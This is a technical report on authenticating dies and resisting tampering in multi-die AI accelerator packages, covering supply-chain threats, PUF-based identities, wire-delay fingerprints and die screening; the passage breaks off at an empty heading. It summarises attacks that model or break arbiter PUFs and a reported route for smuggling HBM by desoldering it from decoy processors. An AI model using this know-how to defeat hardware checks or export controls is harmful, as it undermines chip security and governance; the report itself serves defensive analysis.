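# Authentication and tamper resistance in multi-die chip packages

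## What a multi-die package is and what can go wrong in it

A multi-die package looks like one computer chip from the outside but contains several pieces of silicon, wired together under one lid. Each piece is a die, cut from a larger disc of silicon called a wafer. A die designed to be combined with others in a package is called a chiplet. AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA all sell multi-die processors, including many of the accelerators (processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI) that companies use to train and run large models.

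Designers split a chip into several dies mostly for economic reasons. Lithography machines expose only a limited area at once, which caps the size of a single die. Small dies are also less likely to contain a defect than large ones, and a designer can reuse a finished die in several products. But splitting a chip also weakens its security. In a single-die chip, the wires between the processor and the circuits that hold its keys are buried in the silicon, and the whole die comes from one production line. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, an article that promotes the security products of the chip company Rambus, points out that the edge of the die used to be the boundary of trust and no longer is. An attacker can now reach the rest of the package through one poorly protected die or the wiring between dies.

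### From wafer to package

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints many copies of a die on each wafer and tests them. An assembler takes the dies that pass and sets them side by side on an interposer, a layer, often silicon, that carries the wires between them. Solder bumps about 30 to 60 micrometres apart connect the dies to the interposer, and vertical conductors run down through it. The assembler then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the contacts far enough apart for an ordinary server board. A lid on top protects the dies and carries off heat.

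A passive interposer holds only wires, while an active one also contains logic, usually made in an older and cheaper process, and can therefore inspect or change the traffic that crosses it. Instead of one large slab of silicon, some packages use bridges, which are small pieces that carry the wires between two neighbouring dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has produced a package type with embedded bridges in volume since 2024.

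Memory arrives as ready-made stacks. The Micron stack described in TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* has twelve memory dies on top of a logic die and holds 36 gigabytes. A current accelerator has several such stacks. NVIDIA's GB100 combines two processor dies, each close to the largest size lithography allows, with eight memory stacks from SK hynix, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of a part from a server.

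Estimating the overhead of a defence requires a fixed design, so this report uses an invented AI accelerator as its example. The package has eleven parts on a silicon interposer, counting each memory stack as one: two compute dies, eight memory stacks and one security chiplet. With stacks of thirteen dies each, like Micron's, it would contain 107 dies, plus the interposer. The security chiplet holds the root of trust, which is the hardware that the other security checks rely on to work correctly, and it accepts or rejects the other dies. The two compute dies exchange data over a link that carries 5 terabytes per second each way.

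Apart from the security chiplet, the design is close to real products. NVIDIA gives 10 terabytes per second for the link between the two dies of its Blackwell Ultra, which equals the example's capacity if that figure counts both directions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* describes the company's later Rubin accelerator, which also has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, with separate silicon for input and output.

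### Who handles it

NVIDIA owns no chip factories, and its accelerators pass through many companies. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries; SK hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers; and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package the final products. The products then go to distributors, server makers and cloud companies. A February 2026 US licence for sales of the H200 accelerator to particular Chinese customers adds another stop, an inspection in the United States before shipment.

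The designers of each die, and the vendors that license ready-made circuit blocks to them, work upstream of the foundry. The integrator, which is NVIDIA for the GB100, chooses the dies and commissions the assembly. TSMC also runs plants that assemble and test packages, so the same company may make a compute die and join it to the other dies in the package. *InterPUF* (2026), a proposal for authenticating dies through the interposer, describes every outsourced step as trading security assurance for a faster design cycle.

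Different companies may install keys and identities in a package at different stages. Arm, which licenses processor designs to many chip companies, includes a threat model in its specification for chiplet systems (Arm, 2025). The model covers a life cycle of manufacture, three rounds of provisioning (writing keys, identities and security settings into the hardware), operation and disposal. The first round is for the separate dies and any interposer, the second takes place when the packager puts them together, and the third when an equipment maker builds the package into a product. Each round gives somebody a chance to copy a secret or install the wrong one. The life cycle includes disposal because a discarded die with valid credentials could return to the market.

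There is barely a market yet for packages that combine dies from many unrelated companies, though much of the research on this subject assumes one. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, state that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in present systems and a second makes them. Memory stacks are a partial exception because they come from separate companies. Williams and colleagues expect economic pressure to spread design and fabrication across many more companies, some of them untrustworthy, and there are signs of this shift. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* reports that NVIDIA will supply base dies for the memory stacks in other companies' accelerators, starting with Amazon's Trainium4. Arm has given a vendor-neutral chiplet specification to the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs.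 UCIe, an open standard for the links between dies, also supports the shift.

The threat from combining dies from different vendors is still mostly in the future. Packages on sale today are already exposed to dishonest foundry workers, people who swap parts in a warehouse, and owners with microscopes, because these attacks don't require a multi-vendor market.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

The same few cryptographic tools appear in almost every defence. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A device that stores the hash of its approved firmware (the built-in software that runs first) can therefore check that its firmware is the approved copy. But a hash involves no secret,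 so an attacker who can replace both the firmware and the stored hash can defeat the check.

A message authentication code (MAC) lets a receiver detect altered messages by using a secret key K that it shares with the sender. The sender computes a short value t = MAC(K, m) from the message m and sends both m and t. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the result with t. An attacker who alters m cannot produce the matching t without K. *ToSHI*, a survey of security in multi-die packages, suggests hash-based MACs for signals between dies that need protection from alteration. Signals that must stay secret need encryption as well. The drawback of a shared key is that it is stored in two places, and either holder can forge messages from the other.

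Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key to make signatures and a public key to check them. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. A company can keep its private key in a vault, sign its firmware there, and put the public key in every die it sells. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. If a die's maker has signed the die's public key, anyone who trusts the maker's own key can check the die without having encountered it before.

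These measures do not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. A nonce, which is a number used only once and generally random, does. Suppose the security chiplet in the example package shares a key K with a compute die. The security chiplet sends a nonce N, and the compute die returns MAC(K, N, h), where h is the hash of its firmware. The security chiplet then computes the same MAC from the approved hash and compares the two. A recorded reply fails this check because N has changed. Such a report of what a device is and what it runs is called attestation. Secure boot is a separate measure in which the start-up sequence runs only firmware with a valid signature.

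The exchange proves that something holding the key K received N and reported h, but it does not verify the rest of the circuit. If someone at the foundry added a malicious circuit before the key was installed, the die will still pass every time.

### The threats, and where each one enters

Vashistha and colleagues sort the threats into three tiers (chiplet, interposer and whole package). Passing checks at one tier is little evidence that the next is secure. Genuine dies can sit on an interposer that has been tampered with, and a buyer can still compromise a package built entirely from sound parts. They acknowledge that much of their list carries over from research on single-die chips. They describe plausible threats but don't indicate how often any of them occur.

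Counterfeit dies enter the supply chain at the foundry or between the foundry and the assembler. Some are recycled, meaning they were removed from used packages and sold as new. Others carry forged markings for a higher grade, failed their tests but were sold anyway, or are copies of a competitor's design. A foundry can also make more dies than the designer ordered. These are hard to detect because they are made with the right masks and work correctly, but they are missing from the designer's records. Vashistha and colleagues think that recycling single dies is less attractive than recycling whole packages, since a die may break during removal. They also doubt that an assembler would overproduce complete packages, because it would first have to obtain the extra dies.

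Substitution means replacing the approved die with a different one. The replacement may simply be a die that failed testing. More seriously, it may have the right connections but also be able to observe or disturb neighbouring dies. An attacker can make the swap during transport, storage or assembly, but afterwards has to take the package apart to do it. Arm's solution is to give each die an identity that no other die can imitate, for example from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation.

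A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuit. It can come from a licensed circuit block, the die's designer or the foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out that even if the designer and the foundry are honest, an insider could alter the layout files or the masks (the stencils for lithography), or someone could alter them in transit. The trojan can then stay inactive until a specific condition occurs, and a software update may be unable to correct it. An interposer or a bridge can also carry a trojan. Halder and Ray add in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs* that the trigger could be something that exists only in the finished assembly, such as a temperature pattern in stacked layers. Tests on the separate dies would then never activate it. After assembly, the suspect layer is under other silicon and is difficult to inspect. Inspectors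 can cut packages open, but only as samples.

Firmware is easier to alter than silicon, and attackers have opportunities to alter it from the first provisioning to the last update. A package with dies from several suppliers also has firmware images from several sources. An attacker who steals a signing key can make a malicious image look legitimate. In a rollback attack, the attacker keeps an old, properly signed version in place to exploit a flaw that a later version fixes. Arm warns that in a multi-die system, mismatched firmware versions on two dies may together create a weakness.

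The wires between dies are more exposed than those inside one, and Vashistha and colleagues consider them easier to probe than a bus buried between a die's metal layers. A dishonest interposer maker can build in a tap to be read later, and the package's owner can expose the wires and touch them with a needle. A malicious die needs neither a tap nor a needle, because it is already connected to the shared network. Williams and colleagues describe how such a die can read messages meant for others, alter or divert them, or pose as another die.

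Sharing a power supply between dies creates a path for information to leak. When one die works harder, the voltage at its neighbours shifts slightly, and measuring those shifts can reveal something about the work, including the keys in use. This is called a side channel. The measurements may be made by a malicious die or by an instrument on the owner's bench. According to Vashistha and colleagues, measuring from inside the package improves sensitivity and spatial resolution by orders of magnitude over measuring from outside. Halder and Ray note that shared power rails also make it more feasible to disrupt a neighbouring die with a deliberate voltage glitch, a form of fault injection. Evidence for these dangers was thin until recently. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) found that earlier work on multi-die packages had mostly identified the danger or proposed defences.

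### Four adversaries

Arm grades attackers by their access, in seven classes from AM 0 to AM 6. Most of that range comes down to four adversaries.

| Adversary | Has access to | Typical attacks | Arm's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest supplier | The design, masks or wafers of its own part | Trojan, surplus or cloned dies, malicious firmware | AM 6 |
| Dishonest assembler | Every part and the wiring between them | Substitution, altered interposer, keys copied during provisioning | AM 6 |
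| Remote attacker | The network, or software running on the package | Exploiting firmware flaws, timing measurements | AM 0, AM 1 |
| Owner with a laboratory | The finished package, for as long as it likes | Power measurement, fault injection, probing, opening dies | AM 2 to AM 5 |

Arm puts the supplier and the assembler in one class, but they have different knowledge and access. A foundry sees the complete layout of one die but may not know which dies will be packaged with it. An assembler knows the whole arrangement but receives the dies finished, so it can replace a die far more easily than it can alter one.

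Researchers disagree about whom to trust in the supply chain. Vashistha and colleagues assume the integrator is honest and treat everyone else as suspect. *AuthenTree* (2025) proposes spreading authentication over several dies, without relying on any single party to be trustworthy. The difference matters in practice because a security chiplet that the integrator chose and provisioned offers no protection against a dishonest integrator.

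Arm attributes eleven threats directly to the use of chiplets. Six need access to the supply chain, four need invasive access to a finished package, and one, side-channel measurement, needs less invasive physical access. Arm does not count flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, because single-die chips have them too. These flaws still matter in a multi-die package, since an attacker who uses one to take over the weakest die then has access to the links between dies from inside the package. For six of the eleven threats, Arm leaves the remedy to the chiplet manufacturer or the integrator.

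In ordinary commerce, these measures protect the package's owner, and Arm lists the end user among the parties that an attack would harm. But the owner may become the attacker when someone else relies on what the package reports, such as a seller enforcing a licence or a government using a hardware-enabled mechanism (a function in AI hardware that verifies or enforces a rule about where or how the hardware is used). The owner then has a motive to falsify the reports, keeps the package for years and can refuse to let anyone inspect it. An owner with thousands of accelerators can also sacrifice a few to learn how they work.

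Vashistha and colleagues consider a case in which only the distributor or the buyer is dishonest. Either could hire X-ray machines and electron microscopes at a failure-analysis laboratory, and the connections between dies are easier to trace than those of a single-die chip because they are in a separate layer. Arm's model covers an attacker who probes the interposer but excludes class AM 5, the attacker who opens the dies and rewires their gates with a focused ion beam. A package could therefore meet all of Arm's goals and still fail against a well-equipped owner. If every package holds the same secret key, opening one die exposes them all, but if each die has its own key, the owner has to repeat the work on every die.

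## Choosing an identity for each die

A die can get its own key in two ways. The manufacturer can write one in at the factory, or a circuit on the die can derive one from random variation in the silicon.

Writing a key into the die is simpler. While the die is on the tester, secure equipment generates a random key and burns it into one-time programmable memory, usually a row of fuses. The key then reads back identically for the life of the die. But it also stays there when the power is off, so an owner with a laboratory can take their time looking for it. Whoever controls the factory equipment may also have kept a copy. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, say that this method does not scale to billions of connected devices. They worked for Intrinsic-ID, which sold the alternative, and their objection matters less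 for AI accelerators, which are far fewer and far more expensive.

The alternative, a physically unclonable function (PUF), gets its bits from slight differences in wire delay and in the voltage at which transistors switch on. Engineers call its input a challenge and its output a response. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) distinguishes weak PUFs, which have few responses and suit key generation, from strong PUFs, which accept so many challenges that a verifier can use new ones for each check. The names describe only the number of responses, not how secure the PUF is, and the best-known attacks work against strong PUFs.

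### How the circuits work

An SRAM PUF uses the fast memory that nearly every processor already has. Each memory cell contains two inverters, each feeding the other's input, so the cell always settles at 0 or 1. When the memory powers on, a tiny mismatch between the inverters' transistors determines which value the cell takes. Most cells therefore start with the same value every time, in a pattern specific to that die. Firmware reads the pattern early in start-up and then overwrites it so that later programs cannot read it. A reset that leaves the memory powered gives no new reading, because the cells keep their old contents. The DRAM in memory stacks can serve a similar purpose, because its cells lose their charge at different speeds when refreshing stops.

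A ring-oscillator PUF is built from loops that each contain an odd number of inverters, so the signal never settles and flips on every lap. The designer places many identical loops on the die. The circuit counts each loop's laps over a fixed time and gets one bit from each comparison of two counts. Sixteen loops allow 120 comparisons, but these are not independent. If loop A is faster than B and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. The full speed ranking of sixteen loops therefore provides only about 44 bits.

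An arbiter PUF sends a signal down two matched paths at once. The paths run through N stages, and at each stage one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight or cross over. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs +1 or −1 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges.

The mathematics is simple, which later becomes a problem. Write each challenge bit cᵢ as +1 or −1. Every stage adds a small delay difference, and every later crossing reverses its sign. What matters at stage i is therefore the product of the challenge bits from that stage onward, as *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) sets out:

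xᵢ = cᵢ · cᵢ₊₁ · … · c_N

The response is the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N + w_N₊₁, where the weights w are fixed delay differences in that die. With N = 64 stages, dies differ only in these 65 weights.

### Reliability and uniqueness

The Hamming distance between two bit strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Reliability is the distance between readings of the same die, ideally zero. Uniqueness is the distance between readings of different dies, ideally half the bits, as expected for two random strings. Researchers usually give both as percentages of the string length.

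The best data on how SRAM PUFs age come from Wang and colleagues, who switched 16 microcontroller boards on and off about 11 million times each over two years at room temperature. On average, the share of bits that differed from the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. Different boards differed in 46.8% of bits. Ageing does harm because the transistor that switches on first in each cell stays on and slowly becomes harder to switch on, so the cell drifts towards balance. In an earlier test that sped up ageing with heat and high voltage, errors rose from 5.3% to 7.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that such tests overstate the damage, although the two studies used different chips.

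Temperature has a larger effect. In *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers against reference readings taken at 25 °C. At that temperature, both had errors in about 4% of bits. At 50 °C, the average was 5.4% for one model and 7.7% for the other, with a worst reading of 11.4%. The error rate depends on how far the current temperature is from the temperature when the reference was recorded, at enrolment. An accelerator that restarts after heavy work may be much hotter than it was on the tester at enrolment.

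These are small microcontrollers made in old processes, so the percentages may not carry over to an accelerator. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, a survey by Li and Merchant (2026), gives one measurement closer to AI hardware, for a PUF that overclocks a graphics processor until its matrix multiplications produce errors. About 9.9% of bits changed between readings of the same device, and 55.6% differed between devices.

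Suppose the security chiplet in the example package has stored a 256-bit response from a compute die and accepts any reading that differs from it in at most 64 bits. If each bit has an independent 6% chance of error, a new reading of the same die differs in 256 × 0.06 = 15.4 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 3.8. A reading of a different die differs in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8.

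Under the binomial distribution, the chance of rejecting the right die (65 or more differences) is about 2 × 10⁻²³, and the chance of accepting a wrong one (64 or fewer) is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A normal curve with the same mean and spread would put the first figure near 10⁻³⁷, which is a reason to distrust error rates taken from the tail of a fitted curve.

Both error rates stay low under harsher assumptions. With errors in 11.4% of bits, false rejections rise to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if different dies differ in only 46.8% of their bits, false acceptances rise to about 6 × 10⁻¹³. But the false-acceptance rate covers only chance matches. An attacker who has recorded the 256 bits, or can predict them, can build a chip that returns them and passes every time.

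### From a noisy reading to a stable key

The check tolerates 64 wrong bits, so fifteen do no harm, but a cryptographic key is useless if even one bit is wrong. A fuzzy extractor corrects the wrong bits with an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ in enough positions that a limited number of errors cannot turn one into another. *On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2015) describes the usual construction. In the steps below, ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ.

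1. At enrolment, the equipment reads the PUF several times and takes a majority vote on each bit to get a reference response r.
2. It picks a random codeword c and stores h = r ⊕ c, the helper data, in fuses or other permanent memory.
3. At each later start-up, the die reads a noisy response r′ = r ⊕ e, where e marks the errors, and computes r′ ⊕ h = c ⊕ e.
4. A decoder finds the nearest codeword, which is c if there are not too many errors.
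5. The die recovers r = c ⊕ h and hashes it to get the key.

The helper data need not be secret, but it reveals some information about the response. If the code has 2ᵏ codewords, an attacker who reads h has at most 2ᵏ candidates to try, so the key has at most k bits of strength however long the response is. *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (2019) gives the example of a 255-bit code that corrects 30 errors and exposes 192 bits, which leaves 63. At a 6% bit error rate, a 255-bit block would have more than 30 wrong bits about once in 6,000 readings. Designers usually aim for one failure in a million, according to *PUF for the Commons* (2023). A 128-bit key would need three such blocks.

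So a practical design uses more memory. *PUF for the Commons* uses a random 24-byte value with each bit repeated five times, which meets the failure target and leaves 144 bits of unpredictability in the key. Noisier circuits need more bits. For an error rate of 15%, a reference design in *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) needs 1,536 response bits and 13,952 bits of helper data. Helper data also leaks more information when the cells favour one value, and on the boards Wang and colleagues tested, about 63% of the cells started as 1.

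Temperature changes can cause more bit errors than a design can correct. Zeinzinger and colleagues built an extractor that tolerated 5 wrong bits in 128. It recovered the fingerprint at 25 °C but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. Raising the tolerance to 8 bits fixed this but increased the helper data from 81 to 1,600 kibibytes. Their construction needs an unusually large amount of helper data, and they recommend conventional codes for real products.

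Even if only one key rebuild in a million fails, the failures are noticeable in a large data centre. If all eleven parts of the example package had to rebuild a key at start-up, a package would fail to start about 11 times in a million, so restarting 100,000 packages would produce roughly one failure. A second attempt would normally succeed, unless heat caused the failure.

### Learning to imitate a strong PUF

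With a strong PUF, the checking party records many challenges and responses at enrolment, later sends recorded challenges it has not used before, and tolerates a few wrong responses. This appears to avoid all the machinery above, but an eavesdropper can also record the responses and train a model on them.

An attacker can easily learn to predict the responses of a plain arbiter PUF, because each response is the sign of a weighted sum. The number of responses needed to learn such a rule grows roughly with the number of unknowns divided by the error the attacker will accept. With 65 unknowns and 1% error, that suggests several thousand responses. If each start-up check used 256 challenges, an eavesdropper would have enough after about 25 start-ups.

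The standard countermeasure is the XOR arbiter PUF, which feeds one challenge to several arbiter PUFs and reveals only the XOR of their outputs. This makes the rule much harder to learn, but each added component makes errors more frequent, which limits how many designers can use. If each component is wrong 2% of the time, an XOR of ten is wrong about 17% of the time.

Attacks that model PUFs have also improved. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) reports that models predict the responses of 64-stage XOR arbiter PUFs with up to nine components with about 98% accuracy. For PUFs with more than nine, no attack known at the time had succeeded with 100 million responses. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* presents attacks that need one-tenth as many responses as earlier ones, on both simulated and silicon data, and that also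 break two other variants of the arbiter design.

An attacker who can choose challenges or take physical measurements has stronger attacks than one who only listens. In *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023), the attacker picks a challenge, varies it slightly and counts how often the response flips. Frequent flips mean that the race was close, and this is enough to model the component PUFs separately. The attack worked on a real FPGA (a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure). *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* used power and timing measurements to model XOR arbiter PUFs with up to 16 components and 512 stages, also on FPGAs. With these measurements, the difficulty grows polynomially with the number of components instead of exponentially. Using nine components is therefore not a reliable defence against an owner with laboratory equipment.

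Some defences limit what the attacker can collect. In a lockdown protocol, the die does not answer arbitrary challenges, and the total number of responses it reveals is capped. Hashing the responses before they leave the die hides the individual bits, but every bit must then be correct. It is more dependable to reveal no responses and instead use a weak PUF and a fuzzy extractor to make a key, with ordinary cryptography handling communication outside the die.

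### Fingerprinting the wires between dies

A PUF inside a die identifies only that die. If the PUF instead uses variation in the connections between dies, replacing a neighbouring die or altering the interposer should change its response. Wires were already a known source of variation. In *Interconnect-Based PUF With Signature Uniqueness Enhancement*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used signal interference between neighbouring wires.

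Deric and Holcomb's *Know Time to Die* reports the strongest measurements on multi-die hardware. They rented 20 FPGAs in Amazon's cloud, each with three dies on a passive silicon interposer. One die sends a known pattern along a wire. The receiving die measures the wire's delay by shifting its sampling clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds to find the point where it misses half of the rising edges. Subtracting the delay of a neighbouring wire removes most of the effect of the clock and the temperature. They measured 288 wires this way, which gave 144 differences per chip.

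Two readings of the same chip differed by an average of 68 picoseconds, summed over the 144 differences, and never by more than 124. Readings of different chips differed by at least 686. Deric and Holcomb fitted normal curves to these results and calculated error rates of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. Those rates are a long extrapolation from 20 chips, so the wide gap between 124 and 686 picoseconds is better evidence that the chips can be told apart.

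Heating a chip by about 25 °C slowed the wires by 3.7% on average. Some wires slowed more than others, so the fingerprint drifted, but a simple correction based on the average delay removed nearly all of the drift. The ageing test showed no effect, but it lasted about three hours, so it is weak evidence about years of use in a data centre.

They compared whole chips and did not swap a die inside a package. But when they drove the same wires in the opposite direction, the results were only weakly related. This suggests that much of the fingerprint comes from the transistors at each end of the wire, and replacing a die replaces the transistors at its end. The method needs no logic in the interposer, but it assumes that the measuring die is trustworthy and shares wires with the die it checks. In the example package, the compute dies would have to fingerprint the memory stacks, because the stacks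 connect to the compute dies and not to the security chiplet.

MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) records a patent on this method, dated 23 June 2026. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had helped fund the experiments. *Delay-Based PUF for Chiplet Interconnects* (2023), the published application, describes how one die measures a signature, measures it again later and compares the two to authenticate its neighbour. It mentions UCIe as a possible link, but the experiments used Xilinx's own link. *Unified Multi-Die Physical Unclonable Function* (2022), an earlier application, describes a single signal path that runs through two dies and the interposer to produce one joint response.

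*InterPUF* puts the PUF in the interposer. It assumes a reconfigurable interposer, in which a mesh of small routers can change the connections between dies. Such interposers are still mostly research devices. Signals race along pairs of routes through the mesh, and an arbiter at the edge records which arrives first. A mesh of 16 by 16 routers would give 320 to 640 candidate bits. The controller discards the unstable ones and hashes the rest into a 256-bit value R*. At enrolment, each die contributes a hash of its identifier, its secret and R*, which ties the die to that interposer. Later, the die and the interposer jointly compute whether the hash still matches, without either revealing its secrets to the other.

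The mesh can also be used to detect tampering. Starting with two routes of equal length, the controller speeds up one of them stage by stage until its signal arrives first. A route that needs an unusual number of steps may have something extra attached.

The *InterPUF* design has not been built in silicon. Its designers wrote the circuit at register level, the form from which software generates a layout, and estimated an area overhead of at most 0.23%. The figures for reliability (98.2%) and uniqueness (46.5%) come from a simulation of five chips. If 1.9% of bits still flipped after the unstable ones were removed, a 256-bit string would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time, and R* would keep changing. The helper data that *InterPUF* treats as optional therefore looks necessary.

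Its modelling test is also weak. A model trained on 8,000 responses predicted new ones correctly 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. But the model used logistic regression, which in its plain form fits a single weighted sum, while the simulated PUF combined at least four. Neural networks trained on millions of responses would be a fairer test.

### Which identity to use, and who keeps the records

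Every scheme needs a record against which to check the die, and the schemes differ most in what that record contains.

| Identity | Secret stored in the unpowered die | Record held by the checking party | What a thief of the record can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-written shared key | The key | The same key | Imitate the die |
| Factory-written private key | The key | Public key or certificate | Recognise the die, not imitate it |
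| Private key derived from a PUF | None, only helper data | Public key or certificate | Recognise the die, not imitate it |
| Strong PUF | None | Table of challenges and responses | Answer every challenge in the table |
| Wire delays | None | Delays measured after assembly | Learn which delays a forgery must match |

The table for a strong PUF is the most awkward record to keep. With 256 fresh challenges per start-up and one start-up a day, each die would use about 934,000 entries in ten years, all of which must stay secret. Because of this and the modelling attacks, a strong PUF has little to recommend it for an accelerator, which has ample room for ordinary cryptography.

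That leaves a key, either written in or derived. The main advantage of a derived key is that it does not exist while the power is off. Synopsys, which sells SRAM PUFs for chiplets, says its version also needs no secure memory on the die and works in any manufacturing process. But the key does exist while the die is using it, so an attacker can still attack a running chip. A written key needs no error correction, does not depend on temperature, and is easier to test. For a die that will spend years in the hands of a possibly hostile owner, the protection a derived key gives with the power off is probably worth the extra trouble.

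A PUF does not by itself remove the need to trust the factory. *Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a server computes the helper data, so the raw response has to leave the die. In some constructions, the manufacturer also chooses the key. It is safer for the die to enrol itself and export only a public key, which the manufacturer then signs. A die with a written key can also export only a public key if it generates the key itself.

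MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* describes a way to do without the record. Researchers at MIT made pairs of transistors across the boundary between two neighbouring chips on a wafer, broke them down electrically and then cut the chips apart. Both chips kept the same random pattern, with a match of more than 98% in a prototype pair, so they can authenticate each other without an outside database. But the chips must come from the same wafer, so a compute die can't be paired this way with a memory stack or with a security chiplet from another foundry.

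With signed public keys, the database can be public, but its security depends on the signer, who could certify a counterfeit. For the example package, the makers of the dies would sign the dies' public keys before shipping, and the integrator would hold the list of keys that the security chiplet accepts at start-up. Wire delays could be a useful second check, but nobody can record them until the package is assembled. If an assembler swaps a die before enrolling the package, the reference will include the wrong die, and only the die's own certificate can reveal the swap.

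## Screening dies before they are assembled

A certificate can show who made a die, but not whether the die is worn out, cracked or sold under the wrong grade. Integrators therefore screen dies before assembly, which is their last chance to handle each one separately.

### Kinds of bad die

| Kind | What is wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Someone took it from a used package and sold it as new | Wear, solder residue, a serial number already in use |
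| Remarked | Its label or papers give too high a grade | Tests at the limits of the claimed grade, the maker's records |
| Overproduced | The foundry made it without the designer's permission | A serial number that the designer never issued |
| Cloned | Another company copied the design | A missing certificate, differences in layout |
| Out of specification | It failed its tests, but someone sold it anyway | A repeat of the tests, the maker's records |
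| Genuine but wrong | It is a real product of the approved maker, but not the version or grade ordered | The maker's records |

A die of the last kind can pass every check of its origin. Vashistha and colleagues give the example of a distributor that sells commercial-grade dies to an integrator that expects military-grade ones.

Inspectors of packaged chips begin with the outside. The SAE standard *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) covers weighing and measuring the part, looking for signs of removed markings or a resurfaced case, and examining the surface texture with an electron microscope. A bare die has no case, printed part number or leads. It usually arrives on a film or in a tray, with its grade on the container's label or in a data file, so a forger can raise the grade by changing the label without altering the die.

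Memory stacks offer little more to inspect, since their outer surfaces are mostly silicon and moulding compound. Any maker's mark on the outside is no evidence about the dozen or so dies inside.

### Recent cases

The most relevant case involves high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that accelerators use. US rules bar exports of separate HBM stacks to China, but whether a stack packaged with a processor can be exported depends on the processor's performance. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site The Information into how smugglers exploit this. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Samsung and SK hynix stacks to these processors and ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them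 until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. A broker in Shenzhen said one stack cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship accelerator.

The extent of this trade is uncertain. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that the investigation relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. The research firm SemiAnalysis described a similar route in 2025, through the Taiwanese design company Faraday. Faraday denied breaking export rules, and its president said that nobody could recover an HBM stack by desoldering it. Huawei's own memory is also hard to trace. *China's memory giants have a record year as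 Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company has not named its source.

The stripped stacks are hard to screen for because they are genuine and have hardly been switched on, so they would have valid serial numbers and no wear. Their damage would be mechanical. At $4,000 a stack, a workshop can afford to break many, which weakens the argument that recycling single dies isn't worth the risk of breaking them. Copies are less likely because a counterfeiter would have to match the manufacturing of existing HBM makers. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) counts only three companies that make HBM at a globally competitive scale.

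Fraud involving ordinary memory is cruder. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* reported that some smaller phone and laptop makers had begun testing incoming memory chips for fakes. Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026), relying on one buyer's post, describes a module sold as current-generation Kingston memory. Under the heat spreader, the buyer found older chips relabelled with a Micron code, along with flux residue and unused contacts. heise online's *Useless RAM with fake chips in circulation* describes another fake that had a Samsung sticker but chips supposedly from SK hynix. A bare die has no sticker or circuit board that could reveal such fraud.

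None of these cases involves a counterfeit die inside an AI accelerator, and the available statistics mostly concern packaged parts. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 suspect or faulty parts reported in 2025 to ERAI, a company that collects such reports. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* counts 1,055 for 2024, but one batch of 248 parts from the US government accounts for most of the difference. More than a third of the parts reported in 2025 were still in production, so counterfeiters do not only copy obsolete parts. Akhoundov suggests that high-end AI components are harder to fake because they are complex and regulated. That is plausible, but component makers filed only 4% of the reports and may know of cases they have not reported. The counts also lack a denominator, so they cannot be used to work out what share of dies is bad.

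### Custody records and serial numbers

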